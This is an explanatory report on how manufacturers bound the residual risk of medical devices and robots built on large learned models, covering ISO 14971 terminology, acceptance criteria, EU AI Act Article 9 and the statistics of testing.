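# Upper bounds on residual risk for medical devices and robots built on large learned models

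## What residual risk is, and what it means to bound it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a manufacturer has put every planned safety measure in place. No useful medical device or machine has zero residual risk. An X-ray machine exposes patients to radiation, and a robot that can lift a crate can also break a finger. The manufacturer therefore has to judge, before release, whether the residual risk is small enough. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so the manufacturer argues from tests, proofs and the product's design that it does not exceed a stated value, called an upper bound.

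The argument is harder to make for products built on large learned models, such as software that drafts medical reports or a robot that turns a spoken instruction into movement. These products learn their behavior from data, so there are no written rules for a reviewer to check.

### The terms

Medical device manufacturers take their risk vocabulary from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.

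The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which reprints ISO's guidance unchanged, illustrates the difference between a hazard and a hazardous situation with a device that contains a 220-volt wire. The electricity is a hazard, but it hurts nobody while the insulation and the cover are intact. The hazardous situation is a person's exposure to the live wire. In the example, this happens if the insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), and the user switches the device on (0.1) and removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. The person may still not touch the wire. Given that exposure, the guidance puts the chance of a shock that causes discomfort at 0.1, of a burn at 0.01 and of death at 0.001. The probability of death by this route is therefore 1 in 100 million.

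Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Risk control means choosing and carrying out measures to reduce risks to specified levels or keep them there. The guidance ranks a safer design as the most effective measure, followed by protective devices such as covers and cut-offs, and then warnings and training. Replacing an electric pump with a hand pump, for example, is a design change that removes the shock hazard. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures are in place. ISO does not formally define "overall residual risk", but uses the phrase for the combined contributions of all of a product's residual risks. ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable and leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria.

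General AI standards define risk differently. ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894 define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, as ISO (2025) noted in a draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices. That definition suits business management. It counts a late product launch as a risk, whereas ISO 14971 does not, because a late launch injures no one and damages nothing. A company can therefore complete an AI risk register without stating anything about the probability of injury. From here on, this report uses "risk" in the ISO 14971 sense.

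### What a large learned model is

A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions of them. Instead of a programmer writing instructions, as in an ordinary program, a training program changes the parameters repeatedly until the function's outputs fit a body of example data. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains on broad data and that others, often at different companies, adapt to many tasks. A generative model produces new text, images or other content, whereas an older medical model might produce only a label or a score. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements.

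An engineer can read the code that runs such a model. It is fairly short and specifies the order in which to multiply and add the parameters. But the same code runs a well-trained model and a useless one. The difference between a model that reports a collapsed lung and one that omits it lies in the parameters, and nobody can yet reliably predict from these billions of numbers what text the model will produce for an X-ray it has never processed. ISO lists this opacity among the features that distinguish AI-based devices from traditional ones, and adds that even well-trained clinicians can find it hard to understand how a device arrived at a recommendation.

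A specification is not much more help. An engineer can write down the pressure at which a valve must open and check the design against it. But the instruction "Describe every important finding in this image" contains no rule for which patterns of grey indicate a faint collapsed lung. If anyone had such a rule, a programmer could have put it in an ordinary program, with little need to train a model.

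That leaves observation as the main source of knowledge about the model itself, and what is observed under one set of conditions may not hold under others. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes a racing drone, controlled by a learned policy, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat it easily.

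### Two products and how they could injure someone

The first running example is software that uses a generative model to draft reports from chest X-ray images. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, compares each draft with the image, corrects it and signs it. Each X-ray is one demand, meaning one occasion on which the system must perform its function.

The hazard here is incorrect information, which ISO 14971 includes among its examples of hazards. According to the Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, this confuses many manufacturers because wrong words on a screen can injure someone only through what people then do. Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. The draft describes the lungs as clear, and the radiologist, near the end of a long list, signs it. A doctor in the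 emergency department sends the patient home, and the lung collapses further. A patient can also be harmed by treatment for a finding that was never there, and the National Academies mention models that put non-existent information into a medical summary.

The second example is a robot arm on a wheeled base that fetches and carries goods in a workshop alongside people. A worker asks for the blue crate, and a vision-language-action model turns the camera images and the request into movements. A separate laser scanner can cut power to the motors when something comes too close. The hazard is the moving arm. A worker reaches into the crate while the arm descends, and the model's output keeps the arm moving because a gloved hand looks much like the goods. (The National Academies describe nearly the same case, in which a factory robot misidentifies a worker as an object to be moved.) The scanner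 fails to stop the motors, the worker does not pull away in time, and the arm crushes the worker's hand.

The machinery standard, ISO 12100, fits this chain well. It defines risk as ISO 14971 does, and its probability of harm has three components: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm (Warren Forensics, *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). For the arm, these are the reach into the crate, the continued movement, and the last chance provided by the scanner and the worker's reflexes.

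### From model failure to risk

Both chains have the same links, and a formula can express them. For all the chains of a product together,

$$R = \sum_i f_i \, p_i \, u_i \, h_i \, s_i$$

where, for chain $i$, $f_i$ is the number of times a year that the situation arises, $p_i$ is the probability that the model fails in it, $u_i$ is the probability that the failure goes uncorrected, $h_i$ is the probability that harm follows, and $s_i$ is the severity of that harm. The guidance on ISO 14971 uses a coarser split, into the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and the probability that it leads to harm. The first three factors here correspond to the former and $h_i$ to the latter. Invented figures show how the links multiply:

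| Link | X-ray report drafter | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| The situation arises | 500 patients a year with a pneumothorax | 2,000 reaches a year into the arm's path |
| The model fails | 4%, so 20 a year | 0.5%, so 10 a year |
| The failure goes uncorrected | 10%, so 2 a year | 0.1%, so 0.01 a year |
| Harm follows | 5%, so 0.1 a year | 30%, so 0.003 a year |
| Severity | Serious injury | Serious injury |

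The drafter would cause one serious injury every ten years and the arm one about every 330 years, although their models fail at similar rates, 20 and 10 times a year. Most of the difference comes from the third link, where the drafter depends on a tired person and the arm depends on a scanner.

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the links before it. For the drafter, $u$ is the rate at which radiologists overlook a pneumothorax that the draft has already omitted, which is easy to confuse with the rate at which they overlook one in general. The omitted cases may well be the faint ones that people also find hard, and a fluent sentence about clear lungs may draw attention away from the spot. If $u$ is 40% rather than 10%, the risk is four times as high, and no test of the model alone would reveal it.

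The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance says that a manufacturer cannot find the overall residual risk by adding up the individual risks, because the harms differ in severity, some probabilities rest on good data and others on expert opinion, and nobody can add a "minor" to a "critical". This objection to the whole formula seems right as long as $s$ is a made-up score. It has much less force if the manufacturer leaves $s$ out and keeps a separate sum for each level of severity, such as expected deaths a year or expected permanent injuries a year. The guidance allows a manufacturer to combine probabilities when several situations lead to the same harm. Expected numbers of events add up correctly even when the chains depend on one another, though the sums still leave out any hazard that nobody listed.

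### Why an error rate is not a risk

Suppose two drafting systems each make 50 errors in 1,000 reports, an error rate of 5%. System A makes 40 false alarms, where it reports a finding that is not there, and omits 10 real findings. System B makes 10 false alarms and 40 omissions. A second look at the patient usually exposes a false alarm, so suppose an omission counts as four times as harmful. System A then has a harm score of 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, and system B has a score of 10 + 4 × 40 = 170.

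Many diagnostic models produce a number and report disease when it exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. In *Risk-based Assessment of ML-based Medical Devices*, Haimerl compared a threshold that treats the two errors as equally bad with one that takes their harm into account. When one error was four times as harmful as the other, treating them as equally bad raised the risk score by up to about 50%. The error distributions were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real devices, but its direction does not depend on the distributions.

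Two systems can make identical errors and still differ in risk. For example, the same model might control two robot arms, one with a powerful motor and the other with a weak motor and a low top speed. Even if the model fails equally often in both, the second arm is less likely to injure someone it squeezes, and any injury is likely to be milder.

### Score, estimate and bound

A benchmark score doesn't establish that a device is safe, though people often quote it as if it did. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that developers share to compare models. If the drafter scores 94%, the scoring rule accepted its output for 94% of those items. The rule may give a misplaced comma and a missed pneumothorax similar weight. The items may also come from other hospitals and equipment. The National Academies point to studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy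 on images from other machines.

An estimated failure rate is closer to what the formula needs. The manufacturer defines the operating domain, which is the patients, places, inputs and conditions the product is intended for, and draws a random sample of demands from it. If the sample holds 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax and the drafts omit it in 40, the estimate is 4%. This is a best guess, about as likely to be too low as too high. A second sample of the same size could easily give 33 or 47 omissions.

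An upper bound on the failure rate allows for that luck. For 40 failures in 1,000 tests, a standard calculation gives a bound of about 5.2% at a 95% confidence level. This confidence level means that if the testing and calculation were repeated many times, at least 95 in 100 of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. Even with no failures, the bound is above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of tests.

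A learned model can have a failure rate even though its errors are mostly systematic. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance separates random faults, such as corrosion and wear, from systematic faults, which stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers them. It finds no agreed method of estimating the probability of systematic faults and advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing them. Apart from any deliberate randomness in how it generates text, a learned model makes the same omission every time it is given the same X-ray. But the mix of X-rays it receives is unpredictable, and its failure rate is the share of that mix on which it fails. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the operating domain, and the same software can have a different rate at a hospital with sicker patients. When a probability is in doubt, the guidance suggests showing that it is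 "no worse than" some figure, which is an upper bound.

An upper bound on risk requires a bound on every step that leads to harm. Take the 500 patients a year as known, and suppose separate studies show that radiologists fail to catch at most 15% of the omissions and at most 8% of those uncaught lead to serious injury. The bound is then 500 × 0.052 × 0.15 × 0.08, or about 0.31 serious injuries a year, three times the estimate of 0.1. If each of the three bounds has 95% confidence, together they guarantee only 85% confidence in the product, because an error in any one of them could invalidate it.

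A manufacturer with no study of the radiologists can still obtain a bound. The guidance describes a conservative approach that sets an unknown probability to 1, which here means assuming that radiologists never catch an omission. The bound then rises to about 2.1 serious injuries a year. Further tests of the same model would help only a little, because even if they proved that the failure rate was exactly 4%, the bound would fall no lower than 1.6.

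## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides

To decide whether a hospital should use the report drafter, someone has to compare the upper bound of 0.31 serious injuries a year with an acceptance threshold, the level of risk that the manufacturer must show the product stays below. No formula determines this threshold. The National Academies describe it as a matter for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to work out together, and note that the answer changes with the setting. For example, people tolerate a different risk in a commercial airliner than in the same aircraft on military service. Regulators and standards committees have settled on a few criteria, which lead to quite different conclusions about the two running examples.

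### A fixed number

The best-known threshold comes from aviation. Certification rules for large aircraft limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition, such as a loss of flight control that would destroy the aircraft, to about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour. According to European guidance on the rule, CS-25.1309, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which gave a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. The $10^{-9}$ limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The limit rises to $10^{-7}$ for "hazardous" failures, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, and to $10^{-5}$ for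 "major" ones.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation as proof that regulators can set numerical thresholds for very complex systems. Aviation is a weaker precedent for learned models than it looks, because the threshold applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, and regulators do not ask for a failure rate for the software inside them. The software standard, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development and checking as the software becomes more critical.

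If the robot arm works 2,000 hours a year, its estimated 0.003 serious injuries a year come to 1.5 per million hours, which is 1,500 times the catastrophic allowance. A crushed hand is closer to a "hazardous" failure than to the loss of an airliner, but the arm's rate is still 15 times the hazardous allowance. The drafter has no equivalent of flight hours. A regulator could allow one serious injury per billion X-rays, but a hospital that takes 50,000 a year would then have to show less than one injury in 20,000 years.

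### Bands of failure rates

Machinery designers usually choose a range of failure rates for each safety function, meaning a part of the control system that stops the machine or keeps it slow. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849-1, the standard for machinery controls, has five performance levels (PL). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

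| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | none | PL a |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | none |

The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a typical SIL 1 system and electronic flight controls as SIL 4. For a function needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead uses the probability of failure per demand. This ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 at SIL 1 and from 0.00001 to 0.0001 at SIL 4.

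Designers can use a short decision tree in ISO 13849-1 to find the performance level (PL) they need, based on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The arm could crush a hand, which is a severe injury. Workers reach into its path about once an hour, which counts as infrequent, and a worker whose hand is already in the crate can hardly get out of the way. Those answers lead to PL d, which permits at most 0.002 dangerous failures of the protective stop a year at 2,000 operating hours a year, or one in 500 years.

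The learned model does not appear in this calculation. Suppose someone notices the first time the scanner fails to stop the arm and takes the arm out of service. Unprotected movements toward a hand then happen at most as often as the scanner breaks, which is 0.002 times a year. If 30% of them cause a serious injury, the bound is 0.0006 injuries a year. It makes almost no difference whether the model errs 10 or 100 times a year. This helps when nobody can predict the model, but the bound covers only what a working scanner would detect. The band does not count a hand that enters above the scanner's beam, because that is not a hardware failure.

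The bands are much less useful for judging the model itself. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, point out that IEC 61508 generally treats software faults as systematic rather than random, and is not explicit about how to classify a learned model's failures. If we apply the table to the drafter anyway, its 20 omissions a year are about 0.0023 an hour, more than 200 times the upper limit of SIL 1. Radiologists would not qualify either. If they miss 1% of the 500 pneumothoraces without the software, their five misses a year are still more than 50 times the limit.

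### Cost, current practice and background mortality

Other criteria define acceptable risk by comparison. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) lists three classical ones for which an upper bound on the failure probability matters: as low as reasonably practicable, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good") and minimum endogenous mortality.

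"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. A company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies this cost test between two limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose a second scanner would prevent 90% of the arm's injuries. Over ten years it would avert 0.027 serious injuries, worth €13,500 if society values each at €500,000. The company must fit the scanner if it costs €3,000, but it need not pay €500,000 for a redesign. An upper bound on risk is of limited help here because the benefit depends on the difference between two risks, and subtracting one upper bound from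 another does not bound that difference.

The French criterion, developed for railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Radiologists working without the drafter miss five pneumothoraces a year. With the drafter, the estimate was two uncorrected omissions a year, and the upper bound was 500 × 0.052 × 0.15, or 3.9. Both are below five. But if radiologists overlook 40% of the drafter's omissions rather than 10%, the estimate rises to eight and the drafter fails the criterion. The figure of five is also uncertain. If it comes from a single year in which radiologists missed five of 500, the true average could plausibly be as low as two, and a bound of 3.9 would not show that the drafter is at least as safe. A manufacturer who relies on this criterion therefore has to measure current practice about as carefully as the new product.

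The minimum endogenous mortality criterion starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15. The railway standard EN 50126 sets this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and allows a new technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to any person's yearly risk of death. If one in a hundred of the arm's serious injuries is fatal, the arm causes 0.00003 deaths a year. Shared among ten workers, that is 3 in a million each, which is within the limit. If one worker does all the reaching, that worker's added risk is 3 in 100,000, which exceeds it. The criterion fits a bystander who doesn't benefit from the machine. It makes little sense for a patient with a collapsed lung, who needs the X-ray and whose risk of death is already far higher than a healthy child's.

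### Why medical law weighs benefit

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires that a device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. It also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. US device law similarly weighs probable health benefits against probable risks. Neither law sets a general limit on injuries.

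This suits medicine because the person who bears the risk is usually the person who benefits, and because doing nothing is dangerous too. A surgeon's patient accepts a risk of death that no factory inspector would allow, since the untreated disease may be worse. With a robot arm, the employer gets most of the benefit while the worker beside it bears the injury, and the arm can stop in an emergency. An inspector therefore has little reason to accept more injuries in return for faster deliveries. The protective stop also consists largely of components whose failure rates engineers have measured for decades, so they can check whether it meets a failure-rate band.

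The two approaches overlap. Petersen and colleagues note that, under the MDR, manufacturers are expected to take account of the state of the art, which in practice includes benchmark devices and the alternatives available to the same patients. This involves a comparison with current practice. Standards for machinery also assume some benefit, since they exist only because society wants the machines.

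The same mathematics can bound the failure rate of either product, but the two can't share one threshold for acceptable risk. An upper bound on harm is enough for the arm, at least in principle, but the drafter's manufacturer also needs a lower bound on benefit. Suppose a trial suggests that quicker reports prevent one serious injury a year, with a lower bound of 0.2. The best estimate of the drafter's benefit is then ten times that of its harm (1 against 0.1), but the lower bound on benefit is less than the upper bound on harm (0.2 against 0.31). A larger trial might settle which is greater without any change to the drafter. The benefit also varies between hospitals, since quicker reports do more good where X-rays wait overnight, so the same residual risk could be acceptable in one hospital and not in another.

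### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its manufacturer, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. After these measures, both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit and does not specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and for most diagnostic software a notified body, an independent organization that certifies products, then reviews the decision. Petersen and colleagues found in 2022 that approval of medical machine learning depended strongly on how the individual auditor interpreted the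 law.

The two-part test matters when a product has many hazards. A manufacturer could accept ten hazards at 0.05 serious injuries a year each and still have one injury every two years. Aviation avoids this by dividing a limit on total risk among the failure conditions. Levy and Perl propose a similar budget for AI systems, in which each type of failure gets a share weighted by how often the conditions for it arise. Article 9 doesn't require a budget, and it also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, which can't be added to physical injuries.

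The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to either example. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, changing when Article 9 applies and what it applies to, but not its text. For AI in products covered by EU product safety law, the high-risk requirements now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

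Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the MDR. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, and in those areas it may limit the matching AI Act duties, including those in Article 9. Manufacturers can include the AI Act's risk assessment in their existing MDR process. A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A major retraining could well count as such a change.

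Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, so Article 9 will not apply to the arm directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. Those requirements will cover only high-risk machinery AI, a status that depends on whether the AI is a safety component and whether the product needs an outside assessment. The amended Act treats any AI whose failure would endanger health as a safety component, so calling the arm's model a convenience feature would not exempt it. But the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment mainly for learned systems that perform safety functions. An arm that relies on a conventional scanner for its protective stop may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

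The position of medical devices may change again. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, the European Parliament had wanted to put all the AI requirements for devices into device law, but the member states preferred parallel rules and prevailed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would treat devices the same way as machinery. Parliament's health committee has since backed removing duplicate requirements, with AI rules for devices to follow in secondary legislation, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to an earlier version of this change because devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that go with it. The loss would be smaller for residual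 risk, since the MDR has its own acceptability test. The clearest loss would be the requirement in Article 9 of the AI Act that providers test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

### Should the threshold be public and fixed before testing?

Under Article 9, the provider picks its own thresholds and need not publish them. Levy and Perl argue that the main AI rules require evidence of safety without stating how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a public authority set the maximum failure probability, and the range of inputs it covers, before the developer tests anything.

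There is a strong case for fixing the threshold before testing. Otherwise, a manufacturer that tests the drafter and obtains a bound of 5.2% can decide that 5.5% is acceptable, and no product would ever fail. With a fixed threshold, the manufacturer can work out how many tests it needs, and an outsider can repeat them and overturn the result. The case for publishing the threshold rests on who should choose it. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society accepts in return for mobility. Someone must likewise decide how many missed pneumothoraces to accept in return for faster reports. If no authority decides, a developer will, by choosing a training objective or a release criterion, and patients will have no chance to object.

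A single limit on errors ignores differences in the severity of harm. Aviation sets a separate limit for each class of severity, and a regulator could do the same. Classifying harms would be laborious, though, because even a single condition can vary in severity. A small pneumothorax, for example, may heal by itself, while a large one can kill.

Critics can also object that a numerical threshold gives false precision. Levy and Perl concede that the choice of threshold and inputs is partly subjective, and that a badly chosen range of inputs could produce a certificate that has little to do with actual safety. For example, they apply aviation's threshold of $10^{-9}$ per hour to an automatic braking system for cars without arguing that cars need it. Their test yields a probability of failure per altered image, so someone still has to estimate how often glare or a scratched lens occurs on the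 road, and that estimate won't be accurate to nine decimal places. The objection is much weaker against a threshold of 5%, because a thousand X-rays are enough to check it reasonably well.

The most serious objection to a strict limit is that it can keep a better product from patients. The National Academies warn that setting the tolerable risk too low holds back innovation, and observe that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than anyone would in an aircraft today. Suppose a regulator allows drafting models to omit at most 3% of pneumothoraces, and the drafter fails because it omits 4%. If radiologists miss two a year with the drafter and five without it, refusing it leads to three more missed cases a year, or about one more serious injury every seven years. But if radiologists overlook 40% of the drafter's omissions, they miss eight a year with it, and the regulator is right to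 refuse it. The drafter fails in both cases because the limit applies only to the model's omissions and ignores how many of them radiologists catch.

Cautious statistics add to the problem. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method can greatly overstate a failure rate and so reject models that are safe enough. Even under the standard calculation, a drafter with 40 omissions in 1,000 tests would fail a 5% threshold, because the upper bound on its omission rate is 5.2%. With 160 omissions in 4,000 tests, the bound falls below 4.6% and the same drafter passes. A company that can't afford the larger test may therefore have to withdraw a product that is just as good as one approved after the larger test.

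These objections apply more to a badly chosen constant than to deciding in advance. A regulator could instead publish a rule. For example, the manufacturer might have to show, at 95% confidence, that radiologists using the drafter miss no more pneumothoraces than radiologists at the same hospitals without it, with separate limits for other dangerous findings. The manufacturer would know the rule before testing, and the standard would tighten as ordinary care improved. But the manufacturer would have to test radiologists and software together, which costs more than running the model on stored images.

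## How many tests an upper bound takes

A manufacturer that knows its acceptance threshold can calculate how many tests it must run to show that its product meets it. The simplest calculation assumes that each test is an independent random draw from the operating domain, which is often untrue of real test sets, and that someone can tell whether the product passed. Even under these favorable assumptions, a few thousand X-rays can settle some claims about the report drafter, but others would take thousands of years of testing.

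### When no test fails

Suppose the drafter omits a pneumothorax with probability $p$. It then reports $n$ of them in a row correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, a clean run of 100 is unsurprising, with a probability of 37%, but a clean run of 299 has a probability just under 5%. A higher omission rate would make that run even less likely. A manufacturer whose drafter passes all 299 tests can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the omission rate is at most 1%.

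For the general formula, let $\alpha$ be the permitted chance of a wrong bound, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. Setting $(1-p)^n = \alpha$ and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound

$$p_U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step holds at 95% confidence because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table gives the exact numbers, and its last column shows how long the tests would take if each were an hour of continuous operation.

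| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Duration at one hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 299 | 12 days |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 4 months |
| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 3 million | 340 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | about 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Bounding a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence adds far fewer. A 1% bound takes 459 failure-free tests at 99% confidence and 688 at 99.9%. This helps a manufacturer that wants separate 1% bounds for ten dangerous findings and 95% confidence in all ten together. It can require 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the number of tests per finding from 299 to 528. But each test needs an X-ray that shows the finding, and for a rare condition perhaps nobody has 528 of them.

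### When some tests fail

Real models fail some of their tests. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, covers this case. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ tests. When $k = 0$, the sum reduces to $(1-p)^n$, which gives the earlier formula. For the drafter's 40 omissions in 1,000 tests, the bound is 5.2%, the figure used in an earlier section.

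The method carries over to foundation models without change. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to answers from language models and vision-language models. The bound is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which any spreadsheet can compute. The procedure discards answers for which the model's uncertainty score is too high, counts the wrong answers among the rest, and looks for the loosest cut-off that keeps the bound below a chosen limit. A drafter could likewise leave uncertain X-rays for the radiologist to report unaided, and the bound would then cover only the X-rays for which it drafts reports.

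To show an omission rate of at most 1%, a manufacturer needs 299 tests if it allows no omissions, 473 if it allows one and 628 if it allows two. The 299-test plan costs the least but often fails good products. A drafter with a true omission rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. A plan with about 1,950 tests and up to 12 omissions raises that chance to roughly 80%, while a drafter with a true rate of 1% still has only a 5% chance. The manufacturer has to choose the plan beforehand, because testing until the count looks good invalidates this calculation.

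A manufacturer that fixes a fault after a failed test cannot safely continue the earlier count of passed tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new one is. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. The problem looks worse for a learned model. A programmer who corrects one line can at least argue that the rest of the program is unchanged, but retraining can alter millions of parameters. For statistical purposes, the retrained model is a new product, so its test count restarts at zero.

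### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more tests

Papers on machine learning often use a different bound, Hoeffding's inequality. For $k$ failures in $n$ tests it gives

$$p \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

If no failures occur, establishing an upper bound of $10^{-3}$ at 95% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality takes $\ln(20) / (2 \times 10^{-6})$ tests, or about 1.5 million. The exact bound takes 2,995. Both are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality requires about 500 times as many tests here, and this ratio grows as the target rate falls.

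The difference comes from how much the failure count can vary by chance. A single pass-or-fail test with failure rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and is only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance at every rate. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, 1.5 million tests would produce about 1,500 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be around $10^{-651}$. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that this chance is below 5%.

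Hoeffding's bound is closer to the exact bound at higher failure rates. For 40 omissions in 1,000 tests, it is 7.9% and the exact bound is 5.2%. Unlike the binomial formula, it also applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as a grade for the overall quality of a report. Wang and colleagues offer it as an option that saves computation on large question sets. There is little reason to use it for a count of rare failures, so when someone claims that a model needs millions of tests, it is worth checking which inequality produced the number.

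Günther and Liggesmeyer instead try to get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. They assume that a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution and estimate how much of that distribution lies on the wrong side of the cut-off. In a simulation, their estimated upper bound fell from 12.3% with 150 test points to 7.9% with 300. The exact method, applied to the errors they counted (9 in 150 and 16 in 300), gives roughly 10% and 8%, so the extra assumption gained almost nothing in this example. They also acknowledge that their bound has no mathematical guarantee. Their method needs a single score, which the drafter doesn't produce.

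### From demands to hours

Thresholds for machinery are rates per hour, while tests of a model usually yield a rate per demand. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), connect the two. If a system receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

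$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

The failure rate per hour is therefore about $Kp$. Workers reach into the robot arm's path about once an hour, so if each reach counts as an input, the failure rates per hour and per input are about the same. If every command to the motors counts as an input instead, and the robot issues ten commands a second, a limit of $10^{-6}$ failures an hour becomes $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ per command. Successive commands come from nearly identical camera images, so they are far from independent, and an hour of trouble-free running can't be counted as 36,000 passed tests.

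PL d allows a robot arm's protective stop at most $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures an hour. To show by running the arm that the stop meets this limit, a manufacturer would need 3 million hours without a failure, which would take one arm 1,500 years at 2,000 hours a year. Machinery makers avoid the wait by calculating the stop's failure rate from those of its components, but a learned model has no components with known failure rates.

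### The impossibility arguments

Aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour is not absurdly strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini. But it is hard to check by testing. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, considered a system that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a tester would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that ends at its first failure provides very weak evidence, so a convincing result would take even longer.

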